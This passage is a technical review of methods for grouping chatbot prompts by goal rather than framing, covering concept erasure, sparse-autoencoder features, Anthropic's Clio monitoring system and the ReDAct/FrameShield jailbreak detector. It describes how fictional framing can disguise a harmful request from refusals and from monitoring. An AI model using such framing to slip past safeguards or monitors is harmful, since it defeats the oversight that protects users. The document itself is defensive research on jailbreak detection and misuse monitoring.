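The eraser makes the means for the two framings equal, as intended. But the two common kinds of prompt, which have different goals, are now only 0.4 apart, while plain and fictional requests to hot-wire a car are 1.6 apart. K-means with two clusters gets its lowest squared error, about 19, by separating five of the unusual prompts from the rest, compared with 23 for a split by goal. The eraser has removed most of the difference in goal between the common prompts, and framing still affects the distance between prompts with the same goal.

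He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, show that this is unavoidable. Suppose a share $q$ of the prompts is harmful, and shares $r_1$ of the harmful prompts and $r_0$ of the harmless ones come from source A. Let $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ be the mean embeddings of the harmful and harmless prompts, and $c_1$ and $c_0$ the covariances between embedding and source within each class. Then

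$$\mathrm{Cov}(x,\text{source})=q\,c_1+(1-q)\,c_0+q(1-q)(r_1-r_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)$$

LEACE sets the left side to zero. If the source is correlated with harm, $r_1-r_0$ isn't zero. Either the harmful and harmless means must then coincide, which removes the linear signal for harm, or $c_1$ and $c_0$ can't both be zero, so the source still has a linear effect within at least one class. If every harmful prompt comes from A and every harmless one from elsewhere, the source doesn't vary within a class, so $c_1$ and $c_0$ are both zero. The means must then coincide, and the linear signal for harm is lost.

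He and colleagues found the same problem in chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the nuisance was a chest tube, which doctors often insert to treat one. Of the 1,423 images with a tube, 1,253 also showed a collapsed lung. After LEACE, an attacker who saw only the embeddings did worse at detecting tubes than someone who knew only the diagnosis, so the erasure looked successful. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the tube was still detectable, so a probe for the nuisance should be tested within each class as well as on the whole dataset.

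### Keeping the property of interest

To fix this, He and colleagues erase the nuisance within each class. Their version of LEACE removes the directions of $c_1$ and $c_0$ but doesn't force the class means to coincide. On the X-rays, a linear classifier for collapsed lungs regained most of the accuracy it had lost under ordinary LEACE, and the embeddings kept not much more information about the tube within each diagnosis than ordinary LEACE had left. The method requires labels for both features and data that contain all four combinations of them.

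*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) introduces SPLICE, which instead erases the nuisance from the whole dataset while preserving the covariance between the embeddings and a second label. The paper tests SPLICE on toxic and non-toxic comments in English, German and French, varying the share of toxic comments that are in English. The more strongly toxicity and language were related, the more of the toxicity signal LEACE removed, and the more a classifier trained after SPLICE outperformed one trained after LEACE.

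However, SPLICE doesn't retain more linear information than LEACE. Holstege and colleagues proved that linear classifiers retrained without a penalty on large weights (regularisation) make the same predictions after either method. SPLICE's advantage comes from how it arranges the remaining information, which matters when the classifier is retrained with such a penalty or not retrained at all. SPLICE also has no solution when the two labels coincide, because it would have to remove and preserve the same direction.

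Neither method can show how much of the gap between harmful and harmless prompts is due to harm. SPLICE leaves the difference between the class means unchanged, and erasure within each class can reduce it but doesn't isolate the part that comes from the nuisance. Among the 100 prompts, the class means are 5.2 apart before and after either method, although prompts that differ only in goal are 2 apart. The rest comes from the average difference in framing between the two goals. These methods can help a classifier or improve comparisons within a class, but an analyst who used them to measure the separation between harmful and harmless requests could still overestimate it.

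For that purpose, it may be better to learn the nuisance direction from prompts whose harmfulness doesn't vary. In the example, an eraser fitted only to the questions about tyres removes only framing, because the plain and fictional versions have the same goal. Applied to all 100 prompts, it leaves the two goals exactly 2 apart. For AdvBench and Alpaca, the analyst could fit an eraser on Alpaca and on harmless rewrites of AdvBench, such as the one about making bread, then apply it to the harmful originals.

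Erasing the dataset's style from the embeddings assumes that the style affects harmful and harmless prompts in the same way. It also requires rewrites that keep the style without adding oddities, and the awkward substitutions in existing rewrites suggest that this takes some care. A small set of harmful prompts in Alpaca's style would test whether the erasure works. If it does, their embeddings should lie close to those of AdvBench prompts that ask for the same things.

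### When harm is the most prominent structure

Erasing without labels can cause the same loss even when source and harm are uncorrelated. These methods remove whatever is most prominent in the embeddings, assuming it is a nuisance. In the experiments on finding knowledge in Chinchilla, the first principal component tracked the random words added to film reviews. In the same layer of the same network, it tracked the correct answer for the encyclopaedia texts. Deleting it would help with the film reviews but destroy the property of interest in the encyclopaedia texts.

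Harmfulness could be the prominent feature in a model trained to detect it. In the compressed Llama Guard activations, the direction with the most variance also tracked jailbreaks best, so PCA erasure would remove the most useful signal. In an ordinary chatbot, the main clusters at the end of the template may be the requests the model refuses and those it answers. Erasing the k-means clusters would then remove information about refusal. This would help someone studying what the model recognises as harmful, but it would be a mistake for someone studying what the model refuses.

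Kiepura and colleagues' results on political documents show that strong erasure can remove content. Clusters of bills, executive orders and news had a topic purity of 0.242 with no erasure. Erasing the source with true labels raised purity to 0.352, while deleting the 20 or 21 largest principal components lowered it to 0.215. That deletion also made the source harder to identify, so an analyst who checked only for leftover source information could have mistaken it for an improvement. Kiepura and colleagues didn't examine what happens when the nuisance and the content are correlated.

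Before erasing a cluster or component, the analyst can label a sample of prompts for both harmfulness and the suspected nuisance, and count how often each combination occurs in each cluster. If the clusters differ in the nuisance but contain similar shares of harmful prompts, erasing them is fairly safe. If they differ in both, the sample should show whether enough prompts break the pattern to tell harmfulness and the nuisance apart. If none do, the analyst has to collect more prompts.

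## Can the analyst choose what inputs are clustered by?

To cluster inputs by a chosen property, the analyst can discard all other information before computing distances. This can remove even nuisances that nobody has thought of, whereas erasing a specific nuisance requires the analyst to know what it is or guess it from the clusters, and leaves everything else in the embeddings. If an embedding's coordinates have readable labels, the analyst can keep only the relevant ones. Otherwise, a language model can describe the chosen property of each input, and the analyst can embed the descriptions instead.

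### Coordinates with labels

In the four-prompt example, dropping the framing coordinate was enough to make k-means split the prompts by goal. Real activations have no coordinate labelled "framing", but a sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies something close. It converts an activation $x$ into a much longer vector

$$a=\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x+b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. Training pushes the network to rebuild $x$ from $a$ while keeping nearly all of $a$ at zero. The entries that aren't zero often correspond to recognisable features, such as mentions of dogs. Kiepura and colleagues used features of this kind to find directions to erase. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, use the features themselves as the embedding:

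1. Run each text through Llama 3.3 70B, compute the SAE features at layer 50 for every token, and keep each feature's largest value over the tokens. Llama only reads the texts, so any person or model may have written them.
2. Have a language model label each feature, based on ten phrases that activate it and ten that don't.
3. Choose key phrases for the property of interest, and keep the features whose labels are most similar to them, for example the top 100 for each phrase.
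4. Record only whether each remaining feature is present in a text. Score two texts by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of features they share divided by the number present in at least one of them.
5. Apply spectral clustering, which treats the similarities as links in a network and cuts it where the links are weak.

The third step, filtering the features, contributes most to grouping the prompts by goal. Suppose each of the four prompts activates one feature for its goal and three for its framing. Two prompts with the same goal but different framing share one feature out of seven, a similarity of 0.14. Two with the same framing but different goals share three out of five, or 0.6. Without the filter, the prompts therefore still group by framing, because framing has more features and the number of features affects this similarity as variance affects Euclidean distance. If the analyst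 keeps only the goal features, the similarity becomes 1 for prompts with the same goal and 0 for prompts with different goals.

### Style instead of topic

Jiang and colleagues tested the filter on 960 news paragraphs written by a language model. The paragraphs varied independently in topic (health, technology, sports or politics), sentiment (positive or negative), time frame (past, present or future) and style (factual or narrative). Filtering for each property produced clusters that separated the paragraphs well by that property. Ordinary embeddings mostly gave topic clusters whichever property the analyst wanted, and so did an instruction-tuned embedding model, which takes an instruction about what to represent along with the text.

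The instruction may have failed because it shifted every paragraph's representation in much the same way, which would leave the distances between them nearly unchanged. Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a common shift explained the largest share of the effect of instructions on a language model's activations. The clustering experiments used only one instruction-tuned model, Instructor-Large, so other models may follow such instructions better.

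The aim of a similar test was to group 1,000 written solutions to school maths problems by style of reasoning. The solutions had no correct labels, so a language model read the description of each cluster and assigned every solution to a cluster. The third column below shows how many solutions it put back in their original cluster. The last column shows how close together each cluster's solutions are in the ordinary embedding space. A random set of solutions would score about zero, and a tighter cluster scores lower.

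| Embedding | Clusters | Put back in the same cluster | Tightness (z-score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Time and distance; money; counting objects | 42%; 94%; 98% | −16.0; −45.9; −22.4 |
| Instruction-tuned | Time; money; counting objects | 52%; 98%; 88% | −15.0; −40.1; −21.6 |
| SAE, filtered for step-by-step reasoning | "First" and "then"; "so" and "since"; direct calculation | 75%; 55%; 73% | −2.4; −4.2; −4.3 |

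The filtered clusters look almost random in the ordinary embedding space, so an analyst using only that space would probably never have found them. However, two of the three are defined by connecting words. A pupil can write the same argument with or without "so", which means these clusters may reflect phrasing more than reasoning. The percentages can't show whether they do, because they measure only whether a reader can recognise the clusters from their descriptions.

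Clustering by unfiltered SAE features can group texts by properties the analyst doesn't care about. When Jiang and colleagues clustered film summaries using every feature, the groups reflected how the summaries began, for example with "A" or "An", the main character's name, or "The story of". Ordinary embeddings grouped the same summaries by genre. When prompts to chatbots were clustered with unfiltered features, some groups reflected the language of the request, such as Russian or Polish. An analyst would have to filter out these features to find kinds of request, but might want to keep them to study how a model writes.

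### Where the filter failed

The news paragraphs were an easy case because no property confounded another, and a model told to write a positive paragraph probably makes the sentiment obvious. On real tweets labelled by sentiment or emotion, Jiang and colleagues found no combination of key phrases and number of features that made the clusters match the labels. Ordinary embeddings didn't produce matching clusters either.

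They suggest that an SAE may have learned many more features for some emotions than for others. Suppose that a tweet about grief activates three sadness features, a tweet about loneliness activates three different ones, and a surprised tweet activates a single surprise feature. All three pairs have a Jaccard similarity of zero, which gives no basis for clustering the two sad tweets together. In *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the same project, Nick and Lily add that nothing in the training of the SAE or the language model makes similar emotions activate similar features. Even after using the filter to select which features count, the analyst still needs a sensible measure of similarity among them.

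The tweets had labels, so the failure was easy to see. An analyst exploring unlabelled requests could choose key phrases that produce equally poor clusters and not know it.

### What the labels miss

The filter uses only the labels, so it misses any relevant feature whose label doesn't mention the property. Jiang and colleagues measured this indirectly by rewriting 500 chatbot replies in 13 tones and looking for the features that became more common. GPT-5 compared the labels of the top five features with the true tone, scoring 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for neither. The average score was 0.80, which is encouraging but somewhat generous, because GPT-5 was instructed to use the closest match when there were several labels.

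Individual labels could be far off. In Nick and Lily's version of the test, one of the three features that increased most in replies rewritten to sound organised was labelled "Qt framework and Q-prefixed technology terms". It presumably responded to the "Q" that introduces a question in a question-and-answer list. In replies rewritten to be funny, the feature that increased most had a label about young adults' social activities. An analyst searching the labels for organisation or humour would probably have missed both features.

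Labels also depend on the texts used to write them. In a related task, ranking texts by a property such as hedging, results improved on datasets similar to the one used for labelling. Relabelling the features on the analyst's own data is therefore a sensible precaution, although it takes extra work.

A feature's label can be correct but incomplete. In SAEs, feature absorption can stop a general feature from activating on cases that a more specific feature already covers. A feature for threats might stay at zero for threats of blackmail, so the analyst would have to know to include the blackmail feature too. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (2026) argues that a feature is best understood as a theme that combines with others, not as an isolated concept. If so, features kept for their tone may also carry some information about subject matter. *Sparse autoencoders for dense text embeddings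 reveal hierarchical feature sub-structure* (2024) reports that SAEs trained on text embeddings produce more interpretable features than those trained on language model activations, so the choice of SAE may also matter.

For safety work, the most serious gap may be one the developer made on purpose. The SAE has 65,536 features, but Jiang and colleagues found labels for only 61,521. They suggest the rest may be missing because Goodfire, which trained the SAE, removed many harmful features. An analyst who filtered this SAE's features for harmfulness could therefore miss the ones that matter most, and the resulting clusters wouldn't be good evidence about how Llama represents harm.

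An analyst can at least use the features to look for confounders, by counting which ones occur together more often than chance would predict. In a sample of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, question-and-answer features tended to occur with software features. Inspection of the texts showed that this came from discussions in the style of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. The same search on a safety dataset might show that its harmful prompts are mostly questions and its harmless ones mostly instructions. The analyst would then know to collect other prompts before interpreting any cluster.

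### Describing the inputs first

An analyst can use a language model to extract the aspect of interest directly from a text, without a dictionary of features. Anthropic's Clio, from 2024, is the best-documented example. For each conversation, it recorded several aspects, which Tamkin and colleagues call facets. A program computed simple facets, such as the number of turns. Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model, extracted the others by answering a question about the conversation, such as what the user's overall request was or which languages appeared.

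The question determines which conversations end up close together. Asking for the topic groups two conversations about tax law, while asking about the user's prompting style might separate them. For open-ended questions, Clio's instructions also told the model to answer in English, in at most two sentences, without names or other personal details. Many of these rules protected privacy, but they also removed irrelevant variation. Language was the most prominent feature in the embeddings of Swiss court summaries, whereas Clio's descriptions were all in English before they were embedded.

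Clio then turned each description into a vector of 768 numbers and ran k-means on the vectors. A larger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, read 50 descriptions from inside each cluster and the 50 nearest ones from outside, then named the cluster, so that the name would capture what set it apart. Further rounds grouped the clusters into broader categories.

Concern about harm was a separate facet. A model rated each conversation from 1 (completely benign, like a chat about favourite books) to 5 (explicit threats of violence or illegal activity). Clio didn't embed this rating, so analysts could group conversations by request and then see which groups had high ratings, even if harmful conversations didn't form their own cluster. On 200 conversations, the ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. Automated safety tools had flagged half of these conversations, which gave the sample a wide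 range of harmfulness, so agreement on borderline cases may be lower.

### How well Clio recovered known topics

Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 ordinary topics and another 19,488 on 18 kinds of concerning content. They varied length and tone at random and used 15 languages about equally often. Clio described and clustered the conversations, and Claude assigned each cluster to one of the known categories. This put 94% of the ordinary conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for guessing. For the concerning conversations, the figure was 84%. Accuracy on the ordinary conversations ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, so language had little effect.

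Tamkin and colleagues say Claude's evasiveness about harmful subjects probably explains part of the lower figure, because it could have spoiled both the descriptions and the artificial conversations. Some of the concerning categories also overlapped, such as fringe conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice.

These results show that the descriptions kept the topic, but the test supplied the correct categories, which made the task easier than finding them. When Clio built the whole hierarchy itself, most groups were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics were put in a group for explaining complex topics and troubleshooting technology. The test also didn't include a comparison with embeddings of the raw conversations, so it doesn't measure how much the descriptions helped.

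### Use by safety teams

Besides the spam network, Anthropic's safety team used Clio to find accounts reselling access to Claude and a large group of accounts that used the same complex prompt to obtain sexually explicit role-play. The team also used it to look for unexpected misuse before the 2024 US elections and after Claude became able to operate a computer. Staff reviewed suspicious clusters by hand before acting against any account.

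Tamkin and colleagues also audited the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. In a sample of 500,000 conversations, they compared each cluster's average concern rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to likely errors. The classifiers often flagged harmless job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, but they flagged only 31% of conversations in a high-concern cluster of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes.

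### What the description leaves out

Every description leaves out some of the input, and the analyst doesn't see what is missing. One user asked for a caption for a clip about why small businesses should use video marketing. The description corrected the user's spelling but changed the subject to digital marketing. This change hardly matters for a broad cluster, but a similar one could remove a detail that separates a dangerous request from a harmless one.

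Tamkin and colleagues checked 200 descriptions against the conversations and found that 96% were accurate. The main errors came from long conversations with several requests, where the description left some out and usually kept the more harmful ones. This bias suits a team looking for misuse, but it would overstate the share of requests that are harmful.

Disguised requests are harder to assess. Suppose a user asks how to hot-wire a car by requesting a scene from a novel. An accurate description could mention the hot-wiring, which would put the prompt near the plain request, or the novel, which would put it near other requests for fiction. Some of Clio's clusters, such as the one for unrestricted role-play, seem to follow framing at least as much as goal. Asking the describing model a more specific question might produce a description of the goal alone, but only if the model recognises the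 goal.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss misuse when a user's real intent differs from how the user presents it. They count this as a fundamental limitation, unlike errors that better models or prompts might fix. Their tests don't measure how often it happens. The artificial conversations varied in language, length and tone, but the paper mentions no attempt to hide the same goal behind different stories. The descriptions of flagged conversations were 98% accurate, but safety tools had already caught those conversations, so the sample would tend to leave out the best-disguised misuse.

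The classifier audit gives some evidence that a language model can discount framing, since the model gave high ratings to role-play that the classifiers mostly missed and low ratings to the alarming vocabulary of a fantasy game. But the audit treated those ratings as correct, so it couldn't reveal cases where a harmful input's framing led the model to rate it wrongly. To measure such errors, researchers could write the same harmful and harmless goals as plain questions, stories and research requests, then check whether descriptions of the same goal end up in the same cluster. Networks that learn separate vectors for goal and framing need much the same test.

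Money is a smaller obstacle. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, including $45 for extracting the facets. Each new question requires another pass over the conversations, whereas an analyst can compute SAE features once and then filter them for any property. SAE features still take more computing power than ordinary embeddings.

### Adding formal privacy

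Anthropic later applied Clio to more than four million conversations to study which economic tasks people use Claude for. Other researchers worked on its privacy protections, which depended on language models following instructions to leave out personal details. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, built a similar system with a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any single conversation can affect the published result. For any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one conversation, and any set $E$ of possible outputs of the system $M$,

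$$\Pr[M(D)\in E]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in E]+\delta$$

Smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ give stronger privacy. Urania embeds a description of each conversation, as Clio does, but it adds random noise when it computes the cluster centres and sizes, and it drops clusters that appear too small. It then samples conversations from each remaining cluster, and a language model picks up to five keywords for each conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword counts, and a model writes the cluster's summary from only the most frequent keywords. The list therefore limits what a summary can mention, and it may have no keyword for a new kind of misuse.

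Liu and colleagues measured what share of the topics found by a simplified version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. It was 0.907 without noise, 0.723 with the weakest privacy setting and 0.078 with the strongest. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the weakest setting to 300 at the strongest. The evaluation couldn't show which topics disappeared, though small ones seem the most likely to be lost.

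A language model also scored how well the summaries described individual conversations, and both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5. The scores may be low partly because each summary covers a whole cluster, which averaged about 150 conversations in the simplified Clio. Even so, a cluster's summary isn't a reliable description of any one conversation in it.

Clio's minimum cluster sizes protect the privacy of small groups, but they also make small groups of abusers harder to find. For its safety investigations, Anthropic turned off these minimums and allowed a few authorised staff to trace the results to individual accounts.

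## Can a request's goal be separated from its framing?

A language model's description of a disguised request may reflect what the request asks for or how the user presents it. Farzam and colleagues try to capture both with ReDAct, a network that takes a language model's activation and computes one vector for the goal and another for the framing. Their jailbreak detector uses only the framing vectors, but an analyst could group requests by the goal vectors instead. The separation is only partial, and none of their experiments clusters requests by goal.

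They take the idea of framing from research on human decisions, where people respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality" although the facts are the same. In their model of a chatbot's decision, the goal $G$ fixes a list of rewards $r$ and penalties $b$ for complying, and the framing $F$ fixes how much weight $\omega(F)$ each one gets. The chatbot complies if

$$\omega(F)\cdot(r-b)>U$$

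where $U$ is a threshold set by its training. A change of framing can then turn a refusal into an answer without any change in the goal. The experiments don't estimate these weights, so the model explains why framing might matter but remains untested.

### Prompts that share one factor

ReDAct learns the difference between goal and framing from pairs of prompts in the GoalFrameBench dataset. Farzam and colleagues built the dataset from an existing collection of jailbreak prompts and harmless requests from JailbreakBench. For each base prompt, they had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 write up to ten versions with the same framing and a new goal, and up to ten with the same goal and a new framing. This gave 5,286 prompts, including the originals. Adding every goal as a plain request brought the total to 6,269.

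They used these prompts to form 86,824 goal pairs, which share a goal but differ in framing, and 89,419 framing pairs, which share a framing but differ in goal. In the four-prompt example, the plain question about tyres is in a goal pair with its version set in a novel, and the two scenes from novels are a framing pair.

Once trained, ReDAct doesn't require goal or framing labels for new prompts, but whoever builds the training pairs has to know what the prompts in each pair share, because that determines what each vector should ignore. Pairs of court summaries in different languages could similarly be used to train one vector for content and another for language.

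### The network and its loss

ReDAct attaches to one layer of a language model and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. It passes the activation $\Phi$ at each token through two small networks, called heads. One head outputs the goal vector $v_g$ and the other the framing vector $v_f$. A decoder then tries to rebuild $\Phi$ from the two vectors together. Training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{goal}}+L_{\text{framing}}+0.5\,L_{\text{orth}}+L_{\text{recon}}$$

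$L_{\text{goal}}$ and $L_{\text{framing}}$ are contrastive terms, which pull the vectors of matching prompts together and push others apart. For the goal vector $v_i$ of prompt $i$, the contrastive term is

$$\ell_i=-\log\frac{e^{\,v_i\cdot v_i^{+}/\tau}}{e^{\,v_i\cdot v_i^{+}/\tau}+\sum_j m_{ij}\,e^{\,v_i\cdot v_j/\tau}}$$

Here $v_i^{+}$ is the goal vector of the other prompt in the pair, and the $v_j$ belong to other prompts in the same training batch. The mask $m_{ij}$ is 1 for prompts whose goal differs from that of prompt $i$ and 0 for prompts with the same goal, so that training doesn't push those away. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.1, which magnifies small differences in similarity.

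Take the harmless pair about tyres, with the plain question as prompt $i$. Let the plain request to hot-wire a car be the only other prompt in the batch, and scale all vectors to length one. The loss then depends on what the goal head keeps:

| Output of the goal head | Similarity to the other tyre prompt | Similarity to the hot-wiring prompt | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal ±1, framing ±3 | −0.8 | 0.8 | 16.0 |
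| Goal ±1, framing ±1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Goal only | 1 | −1 | 0.000000002 |

The loss falls as the head's output represents less of the framing, and it is close to zero when only the goal is left. $L_{\text{framing}}$ is the equivalent loss for the framing head and uses framing pairs.

The comparison with hot-wiring works well because that prompt has the same framing as prompt $i$. If the hot-wiring prompt were set in a novel, its similarity to the plain question about tyres would be −1 with the original coordinates, lower than the matching prompt's −0.8. The loss would then be only 0.13 before the head learned anything, so training would do little to remove framing. Farzam and colleagues used batches of eight pairs, which leaves at most seven other prompts for each comparison. They summed the gradients from eight batches before each update, but this doesn't add comparisons. Unless the batches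 were arranged to include prompts with the same framing and a different goal, such prompts were probably rare, which may be one reason the trained goal vectors still contain framing.

### Why some leakage stays

The orthogonality term is the average of $(v_g\cdot v_f)^2$ over the prompts. It is zero when the two vectors for each prompt are perpendicular, and it discourages one head from copying the other. However, perpendicular vectors can still hold the same information. If the goal vector were $(g,0)$ and the framing vector $(0,g)$, their dot product would be zero for every prompt, but the goal could still be read from the framing vector. Farzam and colleagues also experimented with an adversarial classifier, which targets shared information more directly. The classifier is trained to predict the factor that a vector should not contain, and the head is trained to make that prediction fail.

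The reconstruction term is the squared error between the activation and the decoder's reconstruction of it. It keeps the heads from discarding information that the contrastive terms don't require. For simplicity, Farzam and colleagues assume that goal and framing account for everything in a prompt. A real activation also reflects the language, the length of the text and the word at the current position. Reconstructing the activation requires this information too, so it has to go into one vector or the other. Keeping it helps preserve the activation, but an analyst clustering by goal would prefer to remove it.

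Farzam and colleagues measure leakage with the orthogonality term and want it to be small but not zero. They argue that too strong a penalty could make the other terms worse and remove interactions between goal and framing that help detect jailbreaks. This is plausible, since a story about a mechanic is more suspicious with some goals than with others.

They also argue that leakage can't reach zero, because many goals and framings don't combine into a coherent prompt. But this shows only that goal and framing are correlated. The vectors $(g,0)$ and $(0,f)$ are perpendicular however strongly $g$ and $f$ are correlated, and a decoder could still recover both values. Because of the correlation, though, the goal vector could remain statistically associated with framing even if neither head used the wrong factor.

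Their main theoretical guarantee is that, with unlimited data, a temperature approaching zero and a flexible enough decoder, the best solution has a goal vector that determines the goal and a framing vector that determines the framing. Either vector could still carry information about the other factor, and whether any training method can prevent this is a harder question.

### How far apart the factors are

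To measure the separation, Farzam and colleagues use η² (eta squared), which *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* defines as the share of total variation associated with group membership. If prompts with the same goal form a group, with $n_k$ prompts and mean vector $\bar v_k$, and $\bar v$ is the overall mean, then for a vector

$$\eta^2=\frac{\sum_k n_k\,\|\bar v_k-\bar v\|^2}{\sum_i\|v_i-\bar v\|^2}$$

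The share of variance explained by goal is 1 if all prompts with the same goal have the same vector, and 0 if every goal has the same average vector. Grouping prompts by framing instead gives the share explained by framing. If the separation is clean, goal explains a high share of the variance in the goal vector and almost none in the framing vector, while framing explains a high share in the framing vector and almost none in the goal vector.

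| Model | Goal, in goal vector | Goal, in framing vector | Framing, in goal vector | Framing, in framing vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Vicuna-13B | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
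| Mistral-7B, main text | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Mistral-7B, appendix | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 |

In Llama-3-8B, a request's goal explains 37% of the variance in the goal vector and 18% of the variance in the framing vector, so training has given the heads that produce them different roles. But goal leaves most of the goal vector's variance unexplained. The framing vector is hardly specialised, since framing explains 22% of its variance, only slightly more than goal does.

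These shares imply that two prompts with the same goal have an expected squared distance between their goal vectors 37% lower than two random prompts, or roughly 21% lower in ordinary distance. The expected squared distance between framing vectors is 22% lower for prompts with the same framing and 18% lower for prompts with the same goal. Someone browsing nearest neighbours in the framing space would therefore find prompts that share a goal almost as readily as prompts that share a framing.

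Mistral-7B appears twice because the paper reports two sets of values for it and doesn't reconcile them. In the main text, the separation is as good as in the other models. In the appendix, goal explains the same share of both vectors, which would mean that ReDAct hadn't separated goal from framing at all.

These values are also biased somewhat upward. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* recommends a corrected measure such as omega squared because η² tends to be too high in small samples. The bias matters most when there are many small groups, because the average of a few vectors differs from the overall mean by chance. For vectors unrelated to the grouping, the expected η² is about one divided by the average group size, so groups of ten prompts would give about 0.10 by chance.

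The bias for goal is about the same in both vectors, so comparing 0.37 with 0.18 is fair. Comparing goal with framing within one vector is less reliable, because the two may have different numbers of groups. Recomputing η² after shuffling the labels would show how much of it is due to chance. Values for the original activations would show how much of the separation comes from ReDAct and how much was already there. Farzam and colleagues say that leakage fell relative to a randomly initialised ReDAct, but the tables don't include that baseline.

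*Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science* advises comparing an effect with others in the same literature where possible. Most of the leakage would count as large under a common rule of thumb, which sets the threshold at an η² of 0.14, but that rule was meant for comparisons between groups of people.

Farzam and colleagues also trained ReDAct on different layers. The goal vector's association with goal peaked at different layers from the framing vector's association with framing, which they take as a sign that models process goal and framing through distinct pathways. They describe such patterns as hypotheses for further work. Training converged faster on later layers, and they suggest that goal and framing become easier to separate there. But the loss includes a reconstruction term, so it could also fall faster because activations in those layers are easier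 to reconstruct.

### FrameShield

The detector, FrameShield, looks for framing vectors unlike those of harmless prompts:

1. Compute the framing vectors of about 1,200 harmless prompts from GoalFrameBench, and find their mean $\mu$, their principal directions $u_j$ and the variance $\lambda_j$ along each direction.
2. Whiten a new prompt's framing vector, using the mean and variances of the reference set.
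3. Leave out the largest directions, which together hold 80% of the variance in the reference set, and add up the squares of the remaining components.
4. Flag the prompt if this residual score is above the 95th percentile expected for harmless prompts.

With $r$ directions left out, the score is

$$s=\sum_{j>r}\frac{\big(u_j\cdot(v_f-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_j}$$

This score is the squared Mahalanobis distance without the largest directions. If harmless framing vectors follow a normal distribution, the score follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per remaining direction, so its 95th percentile can be looked up.

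Suppose the reference vectors have three directions with variances of 8, 1 and 1. The first holds 80% of the variance, so the detector ignores it. A prompt seven standard deviations out along that direction alone scores 0 and passes. A prompt two standard deviations out along each of the other two scores 4 + 4 = 8, which is above the 95th-percentile threshold of 5.99, so the detector flags it. FrameShield therefore flags prompts that differ in ways harmless framings rarely do, and ignores how extreme a prompt is in the ways they commonly vary.

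That can keep ordinary differences in framing from raising alarms, but the score depends on the directions that whitening enlarges most. In the Llama Guard activations, directions with almost no variance dominated Mahalanobis distance and made it nearly useless. How badly this affects FrameShield depends on how small the remaining variances are.

FrameShield has two versions. FrameShield-Last uses the model's final layer. FrameShield-Crit uses the layer in the second half of the model where the average scores for 125 harmless and 125 harmful prompts are farthest apart relative to the spread of the scores. Harmful examples therefore influence the choice of layer, although the reference set contains only harmless ones.

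### Comparison with JBShield

The main competitor, *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), uses two directions. The "toxic" direction comes from differences between the activations of harmful and harmless prompts, and the "jailbreak" direction comes from differences between the activations of jailbreaks and plain harmful prompts. JBShield subtracts the average harmless activation from a new prompt's activation and measures the result's similarity to the toxic direction. It also subtracts the average harmful activation from the new prompt's activation and measures that result's similarity to the jailbreak direction. It flags the prompt only if both similarities exceed their thresholds.

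Zhang and colleagues paired the prompts at random. They acknowledge that ideal pairs would differ in only one concept, but they found such pairs hard to get from real datasets. Their harmless prompts came from Alpaca and their harmful ones from AdvBench and another collection, so the toxic direction can reflect differences in source and style. It also seems to reflect framing. In Mistral-7B, the words most closely associated with the toxic direction for one set of role-play prompts included "character" and "persona" as well as "caution".

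The table compares the detectors on GoalFrameBench. Each cell gives accuracy, then F1, which combines the share of harmful prompts that are flagged with the share of flagged prompts that are harmful.

| Model | JBShield | FrameShield-Last | FrameShield-Crit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.75, 0.75 | 0.82, 0.79 | 0.76, 0.69 |
| Llama2-7B | 0.73, 0.76 | 0.58, 0.70 | 0.80, 0.79 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.60, 0.63 | 0.67, 0.75 | 0.81, 0.79 |
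| Vicuna-13B | 0.63, 0.67 | 0.76, 0.79 | 0.81, 0.82 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.71, 0.75 | 0.79, 0.74 | 0.76, 0.69 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.59, 0.62 | 0.66, 0.74 | 0.74, 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.66, 0.68 | 0.79, 0.76 | 0.94, 0.93 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.70, 0.74 | 0.76, 0.75 | 0.89, 0.87 |

FrameShield-Crit had higher accuracy than JBShield on all eight models, though by only 0.01 on Llama-3-8B. FrameShield-Last was more accurate than JBShield on seven models and clearly worse on Llama2-7B. Both versions had higher accuracy but lower F1 than JBShield on Mistral-7B, as did FrameShield-Crit on Llama-3-8B.

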